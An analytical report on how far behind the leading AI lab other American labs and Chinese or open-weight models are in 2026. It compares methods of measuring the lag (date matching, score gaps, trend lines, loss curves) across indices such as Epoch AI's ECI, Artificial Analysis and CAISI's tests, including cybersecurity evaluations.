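A backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past. A forward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the follower's future pace. The two are equal only if the follower covers the gap as quickly as the leader did.

A follower's backward-looking lag can differ greatly from the time it needs to reach the leader's current level, as OpenAI's pretraining losses show. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A hypothetical follower that reached OpenAI's February level in November would have a backward-looking lag of nine months. To reach OpenAI's November level, it would need another nine months at OpenAI's new pace, or more than five years at the old one.

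A stall has the opposite effect. No model released between June 9 and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. Suppose that on August 13 a follower had just matched GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23. Its backward-looking lag would have been 112 days, but it would have needed only 0.77 more points to match Claude Fable 5, which takes 20 days at the usual pace. A company relying on the 112-day figure would wrongly conclude that it had time for another two months of testing.

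### How benchmark comparisons go wrong

When a test has become too easy, followers seem to catch up because the leader's score has little room left to rise. Suppose the leader goes from 88% to 95% while the follower goes from 50% to 73%. The gap has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 22. But in the table of expected scores above, each model has gained one unit of capability, so the leader is still two units ahead.

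Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. This is probably why the comparison of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier found a lag about four months longer on private questions. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, public tests probably understate the US–China gap.

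Unequal test budgets can also have a large effect on scores. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time on one attempt will solve it 83% of the time given five independent attempts. More time to reason or better software tools can raise a score too. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 at both low and very high reasoning effort under the same ECI score, so the score alone doesn't show how much computing the model needed.

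The choice of tasks affects the measured pace of progress as well as the gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, so a given gap in points represented a half to a third as many months. But those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks and allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

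Finally, many claims that a follower has caught up compare its new model with an old one from the leader. This is a fair way to calculate a backward-looking lag only if the result includes the old model's age. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because it drops with each of the follower's releases, so Epoch AI averaged the daily lag from January 1 to May 28, 2026. None of these public comparisons include models that a lab keeps to itself, and no choice of dates can correct for that.

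### Is a point always worth the same?

Lewis's more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The spacing of the scores comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well and would space the models somewhat differently.

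The same problem is more obvious with time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If every minute represented an equal gain in capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

Lewis also suspects that part of the acceleration in 2024 came from the tests. Benchmarks released since the start of that year have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that the new models are good at. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. If Lewis is right, some of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year comes from the change in tests rather than from faster progress.

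According to Lewis, the order of the models still holds, and so does a rough order of the gaps between them. We can safely say that one gap is much larger than another, but not that it is 2.4 times as large. Small changes to the curve wouldn't alter the overall pattern either. Replacing each model's ECI score with its rank gives nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.97.

Date matching depends only on the order of the scores. If Epoch AI squared every ECI score, the gaps in points would change, but the leader would still have passed the follower's level on the same day. The trend method also requires the leader's score to have risen steadily over the period measured. The ECI record has done so since September 2024, whether or not its points are equal units of capability. Lewis's objection therefore does little to weaken backward-looking lags, as long as the models have similar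 strengths. If one is better at coding and the other at science, even their order depends on how much weight each subject gets.

Forward-looking lags are more exposed, because they assume that the next few points will take the follower about as long as the last few.

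## How close the leading American labs are to one another

By the latest public scores, the second American lab is only a few weeks behind the first. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is about 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic first reached OpenAI's present level with Fable 5.2, which it released in November, no later than the 17th. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's best model on October 27 was Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 58. On December 5, OpenAI's backward-looking lag, the time since Anthropic reached OpenAI's present level, was therefore between 18 and 34 days.

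Google DeepMind is about as close. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, a score Anthropic also first passed with Fable 5.2. But Google caught up suddenly. On October 27 its best model was still Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic.

The top two labs on this index are within five points of each other in every ranking below. The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the June scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the July scores from a later Decoder article.

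| 2026 | First lab | Second lab | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | OpenAI (GPT-5.2), 50 | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), 49 | 1 |
| June 16 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5), 60 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5), 55 | 5 |
| Late July | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5), 61 | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol), 59 | 2 |
| Early September | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1), 53 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), 53 | 0 |
| October 27 | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5), 58 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), 57 | 1 |
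| November 17 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), 65 | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra), about 62 | 3 |

Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times during the year, so only scores in the same row are comparable. In September, for example, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by five points when it was released, but the gap disappeared within about a week, after Artificial Analysis replaced one test and added another.

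### Who has led since 2023

The ECI allows a longer comparison because it covers models from 2023 to 2026. The table below tracks the record score in Epoch AI's September data, except in the last row, which uses the later scores that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The margin is how far the new leader's first record beat the previous record.

| Leading lab | From | Days in front | Margin in points | Record models |
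| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 | – | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 | 0.3 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 | 1.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 | 1.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 | 6.6 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 16 | 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 | 2.4 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro |
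| Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | 23 | 2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 | 2.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | 86 | 0.8 | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | – | 2 | GPT-6 Astra |

The lead changed hands ten times in three and a half years, but OpenAI held it for 80% of the days up to September 3, compared with 17% for Anthropic and 3% for Google. Rivals overtook OpenAI five times but never stayed ahead for as long as three months, and Google's two leads lasted 39 days in total.

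Counting models instead of labs makes the race look more volatile. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The September data also has 17 leading models, but eight of them were OpenAI beating its own record.

Most of the margins are small. In eight of the nine changes of leader up to June 2026, the new leader's 90% interval overlapped with the old leader's. The exception was in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

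The June 2026 change is especially doubtful. In the slightly older scores behind the count of 17 models, OpenAI still led, with 161.29 points for GPT-5.5 Pro against 161.00 for Claude Fable 5. By those scores, Anthropic would have led for about two days instead of 86, from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 around September 1 to the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, as Hong reported.

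### Did Claude Mythos Preview break away?

The table includes only models with public scores. That matters most for spring 2026, when Anthropic seemed to be pulling ahead of the other labs. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the general public. The Epoch AI data lists an early version of the model without a score.

Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on an internal version of the ECI that includes some of the company's own benchmarks. Its earlier models had improved at a nearly constant 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. It scored roughly 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

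The size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI at that point depends on how the internal scale converts to the public one. Opus 4.6 has 155 points on the public ECI. If a point is worth the same on both scales, Mythos Preview would have had about 163. That would put it over 4 points, or almost four months, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time.

But a point on Anthropic's scale may represent a smaller improvement than a point on the public ECI. In the scores that Kaplan published in December, OpenAI's o3 is 12 points above GPT-4.5, but on the public ECI it is 9.4 points above. Reducing the jump in the same proportion gives Mythos Preview a score of about 161.3 and a lead of a little over two months.

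The choice of estimate also changes how long OpenAI took to catch up. On the lower estimate, OpenAI caught up 16 days after Anthropic's announcement with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 points. On the higher one, it took five months, until GPT-6 Astra in September. Google's best released model was still at least 4 points short in mid-August, so Google took more than four months on either estimate.

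It is clearer which lab first offered customers a model of this strength. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and led OpenAI by five points on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it one point below Fable 5, at a cost of $1.04 per task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

The models Anthropic has released since announcing Mythos Preview have not improved unusually fast, as they should have if Mythos Preview had greatly sped up the company's research. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was only 1.0 point above the old trend line on Anthropic's scale. On the public ECI, the Opus models gained 2.8 points between February 5 and May 28, or about 9 points a year, which is slower than the frontier as a whole. Nine days is too short for much of an effect, and Anthropic may have kept its best work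 for other models. Still, on the public record, Mythos Preview looks more like one large step than the start of a faster trend.

### Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

The other American labs were much further behind in the summer. These are each lab's ECI score on August 13, its lag behind Anthropic at the usual pace, and its lag by date matching against all the other American labs.

| Lab | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Months behind, by pace | Months behind, by date |
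| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were close together, and the other three labs were about five or six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored slightly higher than all three. The order of those three labs is uncertain, since only 2 points separate Google from Meta.

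Google's position was partly due to timing. It hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among all labs, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies, but by November 17 it was third. Meta and SpaceXAI had no model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, so they would need a similar jump to rejoin the leaders.

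Labs have made such leaps before. Meta's best model before April 2026 was Llama 4 Maverick, whose score the frontier had passed nearly 19 months earlier. Muse Spark cut that lag to less than five months. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, went from ten months behind to three when it released Grok 4.20 in February 2026.

Another way to describe these swings is to measure each lab against a trend line instead of against a rival. The method has three steps:

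1. Fit a straight line to the record ECI scores. Since April 2024 it has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.
2. Find the date at which the line reaches the score of a lab's best model.
3. Subtract that date from today's date.

Applied to the period up to February 2026, this gives a smallest and a largest lag for each lab:

| Lab | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
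| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| SpaceXAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Google and Anthropic each had their largest and smallest gaps in the same month because a lab is furthest behind just before a big release and closest just after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved Anthropic forward by almost six months overnight. The range therefore depends as much on how often a lab releases models as on how good its research is.

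The figures measure each lab's distance from Epoch AI's trend line, not from other labs. Anthropic was always at least 1.2 months behind the line, yet its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the world for 84 days in 2024. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with a score about a point below the line. When nobody sets a record, every lab falls behind the line, and by August 13, 2026, even the leader was 1.7 months behind.

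The starting date matters too. A line that starts in April 2024 includes months before the first reasoning models, when progress was much slower.

### Which lab leads at what

The leading labs often differ more in individual subjects than in their overall scores. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a 2-point lead on the overall ECI in September, Lee also calculated scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, the subject many business customers care about most, it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

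Results for the November models are similarly mixed. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led in scientific research tasks, robotics and interactive 3D design, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in physics reasoning, factual knowledge and HLE-Diamond, a hard exam across many disciplines. The differences were mostly modest. In robotics, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. In 3D design, which human graders judge, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 47 points, which on a standard Elo scale, the kind used in chess, means winning about 57% of comparisons.

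Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but called it bad at software engineering. They found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and thought Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was a big improvement but overrated.

Human voters on Arena ranked the models in yet another order. On July 7, Claude Fable 5 was first in all three of Arena's main rankings, for text, code and agents, according to The Decoder. Google's best model was seventh for text and OpenAI's was tenth, although OpenAI's was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI.

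Price can also reverse the order. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, $3.26 against $7.63. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised both new models as doing better work with less output. A customer with a fixed budget might therefore see OpenAI as the leader even while Anthropic has the highest score.

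A model's effort setting affects its score more than whether Anthropic or OpenAI made it. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the current index at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The five-point drop from maximum to medium is larger than the current gap between the two labs.

### What the loss curves add

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December can't show which company is ahead, because the two companies measured them on different texts and split those texts into tokens differently.

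An invented example shows how much differences in splitting text into tokens could alone distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, and the first has a loss of 0.60 per token. If the second model's system splits the same text into 20% more tokens, its loss per token will be 0.50. Although neither model is ahead, that difference of 0.10 would look like a lead of almost eight months at the pace of OpenAI's improvement since February 2026, or four and a half years at the earlier pace.

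The slopes show how fast each lab is improving, not where it stands, and a lab with a steep slope may not be pulling ahead in products. OpenAI's loss curve accelerated sevenfold after February 2026, but its ECI record rose by only about 10 points from GPT-5.3 Codex in February to GPT-6 Astra in September. That is at most 17 points a year, not far above the usual 14. Some of the improvement may not have reached products yet, since labs need months to turn a pretrained model into one.

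### The gap in months

An average over a longer period shows the usual distance between the labs better than any single ranking. ECI scores give the gap between the top two American labs for each of the 589 days from January 1, 2025, to August 13, 2026.

On May 1, 2026, for example, OpenAI was first with GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic was second with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had first passed Opus 4.7's score on February 5, so Anthropic was 85 days behind. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models treated scores within one point as equal. By that rule, OpenAI first beat Opus 4.7's score on March 5, and Anthropic was 57 days behind.

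| Method | Average gap between first and second |
| --- | --- |
| Difference in score | 2.8 points, or 2.4 months at the usual pace |
| Matching dates | 2.7 months |
| Matching dates, with scores within one point equal | 1.1 months |

The second American lab has therefore usually been one to three months behind the first, but the gap has ranged from zero, whenever a new lab took the lead, to seven months, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. But Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's best models were then within 0.2 points of o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and the one-point rule cuts the seven-month lag to a little over three months.

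OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power per answer, also widen the gap. After the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic, the largest difference since early 2025. With only the standard GPT-5.5, its lead would have been 2.7 points.

For much of this period, the scores couldn't reliably show which lab was first. The two labs were less than one point apart on 22% of the days, and their 90% intervals overlapped on 67%. Overlap exaggerates the number of ties, because intervals can overlap even when one model is very probably better. The gap was therefore within measurement error somewhere between a fifth and two thirds of the time.

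## How far Chinese labs are behind the American frontier

Estimates of how far Chinese labs trail the American frontier in 2026 range from five weeks to nine months. They differ mostly because they use different tests, and because some compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones.

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated lags from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, used Arena votes, and Mozilla's *The State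 of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons.

Two estimates cover only cybersecurity, one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the other from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. Bloomberg Intelligence gives the gap as a percentage, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also gives a percentage. The highest figure for late 2026 is Ahmed's warning about where Chinese labs may end up, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

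| Date | Source | Follower | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese model | Arena votes | 39 points |
| April 2026 | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own tests | about 8 months |
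| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese models | Percentage | 6% |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top Chinese models | Percentage | about 3% |
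| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models | Forecast | up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The percentages are the least useful of these figures, because they don't convert to months and they depend heavily on the tests. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, which moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from 5% below the leader to 21% below. Now that Claude Fable 5.2 leads, Kimi is 29% below.

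### "Effectively closed" and "eight months behind"

In spring 2026, Stanford's AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed, while CAISI put it at eight months. Stanford reported a 39-point American lead on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That lead means the top American model beats the top Chinese one by only about 56 votes to 44, probably because both can answer many of the voters' requests well.

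CAISI used tests with right and wrong answers. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models solved. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week as V4 Pro, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics contests (average of three) | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
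| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The first three rows support that, with V4 Pro beating Opus 4.6 on two and trailing it by one point on the third. In the last three rows, V4 Pro is far behind both American models. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5, from August 2025.

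Those last three rows, the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, make up half of the total weight. CAISI weights five fields equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each. PortBench counts for half of another field. The three mathematics contests share a fifth of the total weight.

That weighting is more defensible than it looks. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and the mathematics contests can't show much of a lag because every model in the table scores above 90% on average. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions are private. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is also close to the one that *How far behind are open models?* found on private questions, without any government's involvement. These points help answer The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which raised the suspicion that CAISI had a political agenda and pointed out that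 the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI's chart showed it widening.

CAISI's scale also measures the gap on hard tasks, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

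V4 Pro was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model from February, on the Artificial Analysis index, and yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months from that. The two estimates for V4 Pro therefore differ by six months.

Timing explains some of the disagreement too. Here are the lags that date matching gives for successive Chinese models, using Epoch AI's ECI scores from May 2026:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model at that level | Lag at release |
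| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 5.0 months |

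So the lag on the ECI was also eight months in early April, and two weeks later it was five. Averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it was about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. The 3.3-month lag for Qwen3-235B is below Epoch AI's published minimum of four months, which comes from older scores and a different matching rule.

### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

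DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Raschka's comparison gives the same lag. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release.

R1 still wasn't as good as o1, the model it followed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research company SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and gives each its own set of tests. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on a scale where the best model of the era gets 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, which makes the catch-up time 8.5 months instead of four. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

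R1 did show how fast a Chinese lab could adopt a new method. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with switching to reasoning models sooner than many American companies.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was about three months behind on the ECI in July 2025, but by December the lag was back above seven months. After July, the best Chinese score rose by less than one point in more than four months, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, it was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones.

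### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the strongest reaction since DeepSeek's R1. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Arena voters ranked it first for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the United States was six to twelve months ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

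Moonshot's own results looked almost as good. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the company's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks a model carries out in many steps), and that none covered cybersecurity or serious mathematics.

On July 16, Moonshot's K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Those ages give scaling01's lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, also scored between the two Anthropic models, though higher than K3. Strict date matching therefore puts both OpenAI and Moonshot 37 days behind Anthropic, so by this measure the two races were equally close in months that day.

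The ECI gave a very different result. K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI includes tests on which K3 did worse, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On those problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

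Even so, K3 reduced the gap substantially. On the ECI, Moonshot's previous best model was almost eight months behind the day before the release, and K3 cut that to about four and a half. Interconnects estimated that K3 had shortened the lag from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four, adding that "the months are denser now" because labs make more progress in each.

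Practical use also suggests that K3 had not caught up. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking lag, by extending the trend in ECI scores until it reached the estimated level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7. Moonshot's own trend reached that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The trend for all Chinese labs reached it in March 2027, after 11 months. These figures are about twice the backward-looking lag.

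### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, autumn 2026

Moonshot seems to have beaten that forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23 and matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. On the ECI, Fable 5.1 scores higher than most estimates for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro does as well on the ECI as on the Progress Index, Moonshot took about six and a half months to reach the April frontier.

Raschka's lags start from the day a model's weights became public, and Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 days after launching the models. Counting from the launch gives a shorter lag:

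| Model | Lag when the weights came out | Lag at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | about 84 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | about 52 days |

Each of these launches came closer to the frontier than the one before. But between launches, Moonshot's lag on this index grew from about 84 days in July to about 183 just before K3.1 Pro came out. It then dropped to 52 days and had grown again to 95 by December 5. It averaged a little under four months over the whole period.

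The Intelligence Index shows how much the October figure depends on the choice of tests. On the old tests, K3.1 Pro scored higher than every American model released by September 3, so its lag at launch was less than 50 days. On the new tests, it scored well below GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, so its lag was at least 50 days and possibly much longer.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. If it matched their latest releases, the Chinese lag would be only days. But the claim deserves the same caution as DeepSeek's in April, when DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of two months and CAISI's suggested eight. Qwen4-Max doesn't appear in open-weight comparisons such as Raschka's because Alibaba kept the weights private.

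### The lag by field

Chinese models are closest in **coding**, but how close depends on the kind of coding. Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end work at its launch and was level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes code that runs fast on AI chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that requires rebuilding a whole program rather than solving a short problem. It solved 44% of the tasks in April, compared with 60% for Opus.

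In **mathematics**, too, the gap is smaller on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones. Chinese labs were almost level with the American frontier on contest questions by April, but they were more than seven months behind on FrontierMath in July.

Researchers have studied the lag most closely in **cybersecurity**. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

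The Chinese models had not matched that jump by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that one reason may be distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects.

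Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did better soon afterwards. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks on its own, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity overall. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's, which dated from June, on three new simulated networks, even though Moonshot had left material on cyberattacks out of the model's training. That put Moonshot's model four to five months behind at launch. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July while both sides improved.

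For **long agentic tasks**, Mozilla estimated that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so open models are 4.4 months behind. Open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued. That is doubtful, because copying methods is easier than inventing them, and progress on open models would probably slow as their developers ran out of methods to copy.

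CAISI found the widest gap in hacking, followed by PortBench and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro solved 46% of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved 79%.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for China

Several of these figures, including AISI's and Mozilla's, are for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. The two gaps are currently almost the same because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind.

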